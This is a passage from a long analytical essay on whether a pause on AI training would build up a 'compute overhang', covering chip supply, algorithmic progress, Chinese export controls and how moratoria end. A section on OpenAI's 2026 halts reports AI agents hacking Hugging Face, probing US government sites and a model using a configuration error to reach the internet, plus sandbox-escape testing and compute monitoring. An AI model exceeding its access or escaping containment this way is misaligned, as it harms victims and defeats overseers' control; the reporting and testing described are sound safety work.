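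Chip factories are more exposed to a fall in demand. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, and those companies have to decide on new plants years before they can sell anything from them. Supporters of a pause see the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers are cautious even during a boom and would be more cautious in a slump. Critics answer that factories take years to build however strong demand is, and that a dominant seller gains from keeping supply tight. Both explanations could be true, but either way, a manufacturer that doubted future orders could cancel a planned factory much more easily than one it had nearly finished.

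Existing contracts would delay any cutback in chip production. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The products Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate. If sales kept doubling every year, Nvidia would use up the commitments in well under two years. Suppliers might release Nvidia from some of them, but if a government announced a pause tomorrow, many chips would already be on order.

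The supporters' argument works for the rate at which engineers improve chips, but it can fail for the price buyers pay, because falling demand could make compute cheaper. A 75% margin means the price is about four times the cost of production. If a slump or a new competitor pushed prices down to cost, a dollar would buy nearly four times as much computing power with no technical progress. That is more than three years of improvement at the current rate. Nvidia would resist such a cut, and it couldn't pay for research if it sold everything at cost. Prices might also shoot back up once the pause ended and demand returned, but developers would keep the chips they had bought cheaply in the meantime.

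### A pause of months and a pause of a decade

The following table shows how much price-performance would grow during pauses of different lengths. It assumes that chip production stops growing when a pause begins, so factories produce the same amount of computing power each year as they did just before the pause. This is a harsh assumption, because it means buyers would spend less on chips every year as chips got cheaper. The middle column is based on the wartime result, with half of the recent growth rate attributed to time and half to production.

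| Length of pause | Only time matters | Half time, half production | Only production matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.22x | 1.16x | 1.11x |
| 3 years | 3.3x | 2.2x | 1.5x |
| 10 years | 54x | 10x | 2.0x |

Over six months, Wright's law and Moore's law predict almost the same amount of chip progress. The true figure is probably close to the left-hand column, since factories would still be filling existing orders and engineers would continue with designs they had already started. A short pause would create little hardware overhang because chips improve little in six months, not because the pause would stop them from improving.

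In the middle column, *s* is about two thirds at three years. Chip progress from 2006 to 2021 provides a rough check, because frontier developers bought very few of the chips sold then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that even in 2023 Anthropic spent just $433 million on compute and infrastructure, compared with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If chips improved at the 2006 to 2021 rate during a pause, they would improve 2.3x in three years, almost the same as in the middle column. The agreement is partly luck, because the older rate covers a different mix of chips, and engineers may find those gains harder to repeat.

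Flat production would limit the number of chips much more than their quality. After three years, the world's stock of AI computing power would be about 3 times its starting size, instead of 16 to 36 times. So the strongest version of the supporters' reply is mainly that fewer factories would be built, and only partly that chip design would progress more slowly. But a cap on training compute is unlikely to stop production from growing by itself, because the runs it forbids use so little of the world's compute. A broad ban on frontier research is more likely to stop that growth.

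The ten-year row has the widest spread and the least evidence behind it, since the wartime data cover less than six years. The part of progress that came with time must also have had causes, such as advances in other industries. The chip industry now earns so much from AI that it may have fewer outside sources of progress to draw on if AI spending shrinks for a decade. But ten years is long enough for robots or other new products to replace the lost orders.

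Chipmakers' decisions would also depend on how long they expected the pause to last. If governments announced a ten-year halt, chipmakers could cancel factories in the first year. If governments instead announced a six-month halt and kept renewing it for ten years, chipmakers might keep building for several years in the hope of a restart, which would leave a larger stock of chips.

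## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute is capped

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the rates in the overhang totals, which assume that a pause leaves it unchanged. A cap on compute could raise that rate by giving researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute. It could also lower the rate, because researchers need compute to find those methods.

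### Scarcity as a spur to invention

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks was thinking of expensive labour and labour-saving machines. The economist Wilfred Salter later objected that firms want to cut total costs and have no reason to prefer a saving on labour to an equal saving on anything else.

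Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) answers by asking which inventions pay best. Saving an expensive input is worth more per unit saved, but an invention that works with a plentiful input has a bigger market. Scarcity therefore pulls in both directions. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Applied to compute (*C*) and labour (*L*), the model gives

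*R* = *k* × (*C*/*L*)^(σ − 1)

where *R* is how efficiently people use compute relative to labour, and *k* is a constant. Suppose a cap cuts the ratio of compute to labour to a hundredth of what it would have been. If σ is 0.5, the two inputs are hard to swap, and *R* eventually rises tenfold as inventors concentrate on saving compute. If σ is 2, *R* falls to a hundredth, because inventors turn to whatever can replace compute. Scarcity leads people to use an input more efficiently only when they can't easily do without it.

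David Popp measured how strongly innovation responds to energy prices in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), using American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period with two oil shocks. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised energy technologies' share of patents by about 3.5%, but by only 0.6% in the first year. About half of the full effect arrived within five years. If the same relationship held for larger price rises, a doubling would eventually raise that share by 28%, and a tenfold rise would multiply it by 2.3. AI researchers work faster than energy engineers, so the delay would probably be shorter in AI. But patents measure effort rather than results, and Popp's figures suggest that effort grows much less than scarcity does.

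A critic of compute limits made the AI version of the argument to Stein-Perlman in an online exchange. The critic argued that researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for ways to use it, but would look for much larger efficiency gains if they expected no more. As evidence that developers neglect such gains, the critic cited their slow move to less precise arithmetic and their lack of interest in RWKV, an alternative to the transformer (the standard design for language models) that needs less compute. The critic conceded that most methods found under a limit might not work in larger runs, but argued that if some did, lifting the limit could leave developers further ahead than if there had never been one.

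Stein-Perlman replied that the argument holds only if looking for radically efficient methods is a good way to find ones that scale, and the laboratories are not already looking. This is close to Salter's objection to Hicks. Stein-Perlman was unsure, and said that contrary opinions from people at the big laboratories would be persuasive.

The record mostly supports Stein-Perlman. OpenAI was already spending only about 10% of its research compute on the final training runs for its released models, so developers don't have much compute left to shift from final runs to experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) accepts part of the critic's case, because a developer with little compute loses less when a risky idea fails in a training run. But it points out that many of the most important ideas, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and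 Google, which had plenty of compute.

Even if the critic is right, methods that work equally well at any scale wouldn't add to the jump, because developers could already use them in legal runs during the pause. The jump gets bigger only if a new method saves more compute in large runs than in small ones.

### Time or scale

The eight-month halving time used in the first-pass estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. They modified the formula so that a given size and amount of data counted for more each year, then fitted it to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Larger models and datasets contributed between 60% and 95% of the improvement,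 more than better algorithms did.

Like Moore's law for chips, a formula that predicts progress from the date can make gains that came from steadily growing compute look like the result of time passing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of time and compute are hard to separate. They also note that extrapolating their rate over nine years implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, although their data show no gain close to that size.

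*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where those gains came from. The researchers trained small models with and without particular innovations, such as newer optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training). Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the innovations tested, including the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

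Unlike most of the others, the transformer saved proportionally more compute at higher levels of performance. It needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, its advantage grows to 352-fold. Counted in orders of magnitude, 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct come from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs.

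The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which design is used as the baseline. If developers train ever larger models of one modern design, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may come from using one old idea at larger scale, and a training-compute cap would stop that. Those gains also wouldn't add to the effect of extra compute when the cap ended. Developers who already use transformers would get a hundredfold jump from a hundredfold increase in compute, and multiplying this by the historical rate of algorithmic progress would count some of the scaling twice.

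There is little evidence for this at large scale. The biggest models in the experiments were tiny by current standards, with about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Epoch AI calls extrapolating from them to frontier training runs heroic, and thinks better training data explains much of recent progress. It notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scale.

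Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, they would improve about 4x over three years if training runs stopped growing, compared with 27x at the cautious rate of 3x a year. In the overhang formula, *s* for algorithms would be about 0.4. The 1.6x estimate may be too low for a real cap, because developers could still improve their data.

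*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates faster progress, using data on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Algorithmic improvements that spread across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about two years, or a little under 3x a year. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning needed a fiftieth of the compute that the smallest such model had needed at the start. But at the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

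This suggests that a cap would slow improvements in the best models much more than in small ones. But small models also improve by learning from large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a small language model that trained on a larger one's outputs, with about 3% of the compute, and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities. If no developer anywhere could train stronger models, small models could still learn from existing large ones, but they would gain less as they caught up.

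### How much research depends on compute

In Acemoglu's model, inventors can do their research without the scarce input, but AI researchers need compute because they have to train models to test their ideas. How badly a compute shortage would hurt their research depends on whether more or better researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how each company changed its mix as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour can replace compute quite easily.

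Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, the same amount of research compute allows fewer such experiments. The estimated elasticity in this model was about zero, meaning that adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. Neither result is reliable, because both rest on just 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Later theoretical work hasn't settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves both out of its model.

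Under the second model, if a cap on single training runs stays fixed while a developer's research compute grows 16-fold, the developer can run 16 times as many experiments at the full legal size. Researchers would then become the scarce input, unless AI systems could do more of their work. Developers still couldn't test which methods work above the cap, so they might finish a pause with many promising ideas and have to spend time finding out which ones scale.

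The outlook is different if a government limits all the compute used for research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the strong assumption that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If *E* stops growing, *A* keeps growing, but more slowly each year.

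The simplest case is β = 1, in which a fixed *E* adds the same absolute amount to *A* each year. If *A* had been growing 3.5x a year when the limit began, it would grow nearly fivefold over the next three years, compared with 43-fold at the old rate. This again gives an *s* of about 0.4, though the agreement with the earlier figure is partly coincidence. If *E* keeps growing at its old rate under a cap on single runs, the same model predicts no slowdown in algorithms.

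The model was built to forecast the effects of a gradual slowdown in compute growth. Using OpenAI's spending projections, it predicts that AI will complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its past rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays depend heavily on the model's assumption about how much algorithmic progress requires compute, because skilled researchers, human or artificial, may find ways to learn more from each experiment.

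In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) is more sceptical that limits would slow research. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and worked out how much compute the original experiments took. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have been possible with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that researchers could keep improving models even if the total supply of compute stopped growing.

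Barnett counts every innovation equally, however, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a very few produced most of the gains. The transformer shows how both could be right. Its inventors ran all their published experiments on one machine with eight chips, which even a strict cap would have allowed, but most of its value appeared only when developers used it in much larger runs. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale. But researchers who expected a shortage would have used their compute more carefully.

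The computation used to develop new algorithms has also grown, by about 2.5x a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, so a cap that would have done little in the past could slow research more in future. Barnett still expects caps alone to fall well short of stopping this research.

### When a smaller project draws level

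If algorithms keep improving, a project with little compute can eventually match a leader that has stopped. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calculates how long this might take. If the leader pauses, a project with 10% of its compute needs algorithms ten times as efficient as the leader's to catch up. The compute requirement must therefore halve 3.3 times, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. If each halving takes eight months, catching up takes about 27 months. A project with 1% of the compute needs 6.6 halvings, which take nearly four and a half years.

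*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for algorithmic progress. The upper figure comes from MIRI, which estimates 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. The table shows how much the answer depends on the rate.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time to draw level with 10% of the compute | With 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6x (fixed data and model size) | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
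| 2.8x (eight-month halving) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10x (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60x (top of MIRI's range) | 7 months | 13 months |

MIRI's figure measures how fast developers catch up, which is what the smaller project is trying to do. But they did so while the frontier kept advancing, which gave them a stream of new ideas to copy and stronger models to learn from, and a paused leader would provide neither.

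The calculation also assumes that research continues at the old pace during the pause. Carlsmith expects research to slow if the pause cuts total research and compute for experiments, but warns that AI systems doing research could speed it up. If the small project had to make all the improvements itself, it would be much slower than the whole field. Under Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about a third of the leader's speed, so the 2.2 years would become about seven. With a hundredth of the compute, it would work at a tenth of the speed, so the 4.4 years would become 44.

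Carlsmith concludes that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress, which is hard to police, is a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of decades. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same compute, so a regulator who wanted to keep capabilities from rising would have to lower the cap every year. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training might eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor.

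### Chinese developers under chip controls

Chinese AI companies offer the nearest thing to a real test. The United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). The controls came from outside the AI industry and limited Chinese developers but not their American rivals. If scarcity makes researchers more inventive, Chinese laboratories should have become unusually efficient.

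In some respects they did. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model of that kind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of its very rough estimate for o1. DeepSeek also developed new methods, including one that reduces the memory a model needs while running. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, rivalled the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks.

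Chinese companies did this with much less money for compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the leader's training compute should trail by 7 to 10 months, the time frontier effective compute takes to grow tenfold at current rates. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026.

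Better algorithms could explain the difference, but so could access to foreign compute. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres abroad, and some have obtained smuggled ones, so they were less short of compute than the controls alone would imply. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict the overseas rentals. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access. If that is right, compute mattered a great deal to its progress. However, a company fighting the rule has reason to stress the harm, and a longer gap would partly reflect slower training runs.

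Chinese companies have also learned from their rivals' models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames the new chip rules and American companies' efforts to block distillation for delays to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers have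 long relied on.

Distillation also makes the Chinese case a poor guide to a worldwide pause. The controls stopped only some developers from buying chips, and the others kept producing stronger models to copy. Under a pause that covered everyone, there would be no new, stronger models to copy. The Chinese record is therefore better evidence about a halt by one country, whose developers could copy the leaders abroad, than about whether scarcity alone produces better algorithms.

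The new restrictions may provide a cleaner test of induced innovation. If Chinese models fall well behind over the next year or two, much of their earlier success probably came from rented chips and the outputs of American models. If they keep pace without either, the case for induced innovation becomes much stronger. Even then, Chinese developers could still read American research and hire people who had worked on it.

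## How restraints end

The overhang objection holds only if a restraint ends almost completely as well as suddenly. If a government ended the five-year ban in the earlier example by raising the legal limit tenfold instead of abolishing it, developers would jump tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

Other outcomes are possible, and they affect an overhang in different ways.

| What happens to the restraint | What happens to the overhang |
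| --- | --- |
| A government lifts it completely | Every developer can use all of it at once |
| It collapses | The same, but regulators have no time to prepare |
| Milder rules replace it | Developers can use part of it |
| Governments extend it | It keeps growing, and the decision to release it comes later |
| It holds | It may keep growing, but nobody uses it |
| Cheaper hardware wears it away | More and more small groups can use some of it |
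| Somebody evades it | The evader can use as much as it can hide |

If a five-year ban builds up a 100x overhang and governments renew it for another five years at the same growth rates, the overhang reaches 10,000x. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI whose work on algorithms came up earlier) argued in 2023 that this would make renewal more likely. Governments may hesitate to lift the ban because they can see the jump coming, and the jump grows while they wait. They might then keep the ban indefinitely or lift it only very slowly. If Barnett is right, governments are less likely to release a large overhang suddenly on purpose, though an accidental release would be more dangerous.

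Evasion usually releases much less of the overhang. If the overhang is 100x and an evader can hide only 5% of the compute that a leading developer could use openly, its largest secret run is five times the legal limit, or 0.7 orders of magnitude above it instead of two. But the evader would be alone at that level, and outsiders couldn't study a model they didn't know about.

### Holding the limit until development is safe

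Many supporters of a halt don't want it to end on a set date. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, said in a July 2026 interview that a moratorium would be better than a pause, because society would have to find a compelling case for lifting it. If nobody lifts the moratorium until development is safe, the unused chips do no damage in the meantime.

Ord has not settled on what a moratorium should restrict. The options he mentions are a ceiling on capabilities, a speed limit on how much capabilities can rise each year, and limits on using AI for AI research. A ceiling would let an overhang build up from everything that could push models past it, while a speed limit would let developers use up part of the overhang each year.

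Ord also concedes that a moratorium could backfire if compute accumulates and many developers crowd just below the threshold, ready to race when the ban ends. But he thinks a long moratorium could instead come to seem normal, put off speculative investors and get easier to maintain. He compares this to human cloning, which hardly needs policing because most researchers don't want to do it.

A supporter of a pause gave a blunter version of this reply to Bostrom's warning that a pause could end in a burst of progress. The supporter called that outcome a failed pause, and argued that a successful one would also stop progress in compute and algorithms, and that nobody would lift it without a worldwide consensus that development was safe, or at least worth the risk.

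This is a reasonable account of what a halt should aim for, but it doesn't answer Bostrom. Governments can only attempt a successful pause, and the attempt may fail in the way he describes. Calling that outcome a failure doesn't make it less likely. The supporter's stronger point is that a pause with a real chance of failing could still be safer than carrying on at full speed.

The reply also depends on what people have judged safe. They might agree that the next model is safe to train without agreeing that developers can safely use a hundred times more compute next month. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a halt that would deal with this. It would end once it was clear how to go *some amount further* with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before anyone went beyond that point. Karnofsky thought the right period of halts and small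 steps might last decades. Such a halt never releases the whole overhang, but somebody has to be able to reimpose it repeatedly.

During a pause, people may also die whom advanced AI could have saved. Bostrom weighs those deaths against the risk from AI, using models that count only people alive today. In most of these models the best delay is a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the research is slower still, launching sooner becomes better, because waiting reduces the risk so little. People who accept this reasoning, especially the old and the ill, would press to end a moratorium long before everyone agreed that AI was safe.

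### Why a limit gets harder to hold

A cap written in arithmetic operations stays the same while each operation gets cheaper. Suppose a forbidden training run costs $1 billion when the cap begins. If price-performance keeps growing at 1.49x a year, the same run costs about $136 million after five years and $19 million after ten. If algorithms also improve by 1.6x a year, the low estimate from the previous section, training an equally capable model costs about $13 million after five years and $170,000 after ten.

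Those prices assume that chips improve at their current rate for a decade. If the halt also covered chip production, and only the half of progress that comes with the passage of time continued, price-performance would grow about 7.3x in ten years. The run would then cost about $136 million before counting better algorithms. A halt that covers chips therefore lasts longer and builds up a smaller overhang.

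Barnett thinks that even severe hardware controls would delay AI for only a limited time. If an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000%, a decade of progress might bring it back to its original level. That would take about six years at the current rate of progress and nearly nine at the 2006 to 2021 rate. Barnett also pointed out that, by one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing then cost around $1 million. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations to train, so the estimate assumes much better methods than developers have today.

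The political drawbacks grow as the hardware requirement shrinks. Any country that broke the agreement could become very rich, and Barnett noted that governments have never eliminated tax havens, where the rewards for defecting are much smaller. Stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing small experiments and the publication of ideas. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, and that the distrust it created could outlast it. He would accept this to prevent an imminent catastrophe but didn't think the evidence for one was strong enough.

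Supporters answer that governments control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without a world dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present. This is a good answer as long as dangerous training needs large data centres, but it gets weaker every year because AI compute, unlike nuclear material, would become fifty times cheaper in a decade at current rates. Barnett's case is also weakened by his assumption that algorithms improve mostly through small-scale work, since experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the largest gains appear only in large runs. A halt could probably rely on watching big data centres for several years, but not for several decades.

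Erosion is gradual, so it does not by itself produce the jump that the objection describes, but it could lead to one. If a government realises that it can no longer stop secret projects, it may lift the restraint so that developers who have obeyed it don't fall behind. The whole overhang would then be available at once.

### Two bans on the same training runs

Karnofsky's 2023 discussion shows how much depends on how a restraint ends. (He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI capabilities, building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and developing important new algorithms. He worried that campaigning for this would produce something much narrower, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that did not restrict work on hardware,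 algorithms or improvements to finished models.

Karnofsky described several ways such a ban could end. Developers might find new scaling methods that the ban's wording didn't cover. Governments might accept safety measures that looked good but weren't sufficient. Or people might decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had been no ban.

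He then compared two possible bans. In one, the US Congress, with broad public support, bans training runs larger than today's biggest and intends to keep the ban until scientists can put convincing limits on the risk. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no controls on chips or algorithms. In the other, a president restricts large runs by executive order, enforcement is patchy, and the next president from the other party is likely to cancel the order. He thought this would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgment.

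Neither ban directly slows progress in chips or algorithms, so the two would build up overhangs of about the same size if they lasted equally long. The bans differ mainly in how likely they are to end abruptly and in whether other countries would take them seriously. Anyone who accepts Karnofsky's comparison can't reject a training-compute cap merely because it allows the other inputs to grow.

### Whether temporary rules last

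Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, doubts that a ban would end suddenly, because temporary rules tend to last. Legislators and regulators feel pressure to respond to new problems and have less reason to spend time repealing old rules. The coalition that won the ban will still exist when the ban is due to end, and by then it will be defending the status quo. The banned industry will have less money to fight with and perhaps fewer investors. When a ban does end, milder restrictions often replace it, as they did after scientists suspended some genetic engineering experiments in 1974.

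Two of Heninger's examples come from American politics, and neither is a ban on a technology. President George W. Bush's tax cuts were due to expire after ten years, but in 2013 Congress made them permanent for people earning less than $400,000. Republicans campaigned for years against Obamacare, Barack Obama's health insurance law, but when they controlled the whole government, they managed only to reduce the penalty for going uninsured to zero.

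Zach Freitas-Groff, whose work Heninger cites, measured how long policies last after voters in American states narrowly approve them in referendums. The share still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and remained there even a century after the vote, though some of the surviving policies had lost popularity. If the fall was steady over twenty to thirty years, about 80% to 90% of the policies would have survived the first five years.

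These figures support Heninger, but they don't apply directly to an AI pause. Most laws stay in force if nobody acts, whereas a pause with an end date lapses unless its supporters win a second vote. Heninger says that such sunset clauses are uncommon, so we can learn little from ordinary laws about how often legislators renew them. The evidence fits a moratorium better than a pause, which is a good reason to prefer a moratorium, as Ord does.

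The companies opposing a cap on training compute would also be unusually strong, because they could keep selling their existing models. They would have plenty of money to lobby against the cap and an obvious reason to do so. Heninger assumes instead that a ban weakens the industry it restrains.

Barnett lists some past moratoria that ended fairly quickly, including a 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous, and others that became lasting bans, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to become lasting too by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

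A pause can't be very likely both to become permanent and to end in a sudden release, so a critic can't rely fully on both of these common objections. Legislation with no expiry date is more likely to last too long, while a dated pause or an executive order is more likely to end abruptly. The politics can also change quickly. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and that President Donald Trump had just said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

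### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted part of its work twice in 2026. The first halt followed a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release.

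OpenAI resumed the work in stages, checking each type of research separately and restarting some under new controls while the rest stayed paused. On 18 August, after the two weeks were over, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Smaller training runs continued.

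OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that staff must now pause a training run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Very short halts are therefore part of OpenAI's normal procedures.

OpenAI announced the second halt on 25 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) reports that the halt covered training, evaluation and tool use by the most powerful models. OpenAI still released a new model four days after the announcement. Condon reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

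OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

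None of these accounts describes a burst of catch-up progress after either halt, but a burst would have been almost impossible to see. If the compute available for frontier runs grows 5.2x a year, it grows about 7% in two weeks. Including Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress brings the total to about 16%. Ordinary differences between one model and the next are much larger.

The halts show that a developer can restart in stages and under stricter rules, which is the kind of ending Heninger expects. But OpenAI set the conditions itself, and it had a strong reason to resume quickly because its rivals could keep training. Under a legal ban on every developer, different people would decide when the ban ended, and much more compute would be available when it did.

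### Expected overhang

A simple way to combine these possibilities is to multiply the size of an overhang by the chance of a sudden and nearly complete release:

*E* = *p* × *O*

The expected overhang, *E*, is the overhang in orders of magnitude, *O*, multiplied by the probability, *p*, that developers suddenly get to use it. The five-year ban builds up an overhang of two orders of magnitude. If the chance of sudden release were 25%, a number invented for illustration, *E* would be half an order of magnitude, or about 3x.

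No developer in this example would see a 3x jump, because there is a three in four chance of no sudden jump and a one in four chance of a hundredfold jump. Averaging the multipliers instead of the orders of magnitude gives about 26x, so anyone who quotes an expected overhang should state which they averaged. The formula also leaves out partial releases, such as a milder cap, which would add to the total.

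Suppose the government plans from the start for ten years instead of five. The overhang at the end would be four orders of magnitude, so *p* would have to fall to 12.5% to keep *E* the same. The longer ban would have to be half as likely to end in a sudden release, even though it has twice as many years in which to collapse. That could happen if a moratorium gets easier to maintain with time, as Ord hopes, but cheaper hardware would make it harder.

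## Capital and people waiting for the rules to be settled

Spending accounts for a large part of the overhang estimates. At current rates, spending on the largest training runs would grow 43-fold in three years, compared with 3.3-fold for price-performance. But that growth depends on decisions by companies and investors. Spending would add to the jump after a pause only if they held back during the pause and then spent heavily as soon as it ended.

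Investors often wait when they don't know what a government will decide, and economic theory gives them a reason to. They all learn the decision on the same day, so they may all invest at once. But some may instead lose interest in AI and put their money elsewhere, and researchers may change careers.

### The value of waiting

The owner of a new factory or data centre can't easily turn it back into cash. If demand collapses, other buyers won't want it either. In 1983 Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, argued that people considering an investment this hard to reverse can gain by waiting if they expect important news soon.

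*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with an imaginary factory. The figures here come from a 1994 textbook by Pindyck and Avinash Dixit, which doubles the paper's costs and prices. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one item a year forever, with no running costs. The item sells for 200 now. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

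At that interest rate, an average income of 200 a year starting now is worth 2,200 today. The alternative is to wait a year and build only if the price rises, in which case the factory will be worth 3,300.

- Build now: 2,200 − 1,600 = 600
- Wait a year: ½ × (3,300 − 1,600) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 773

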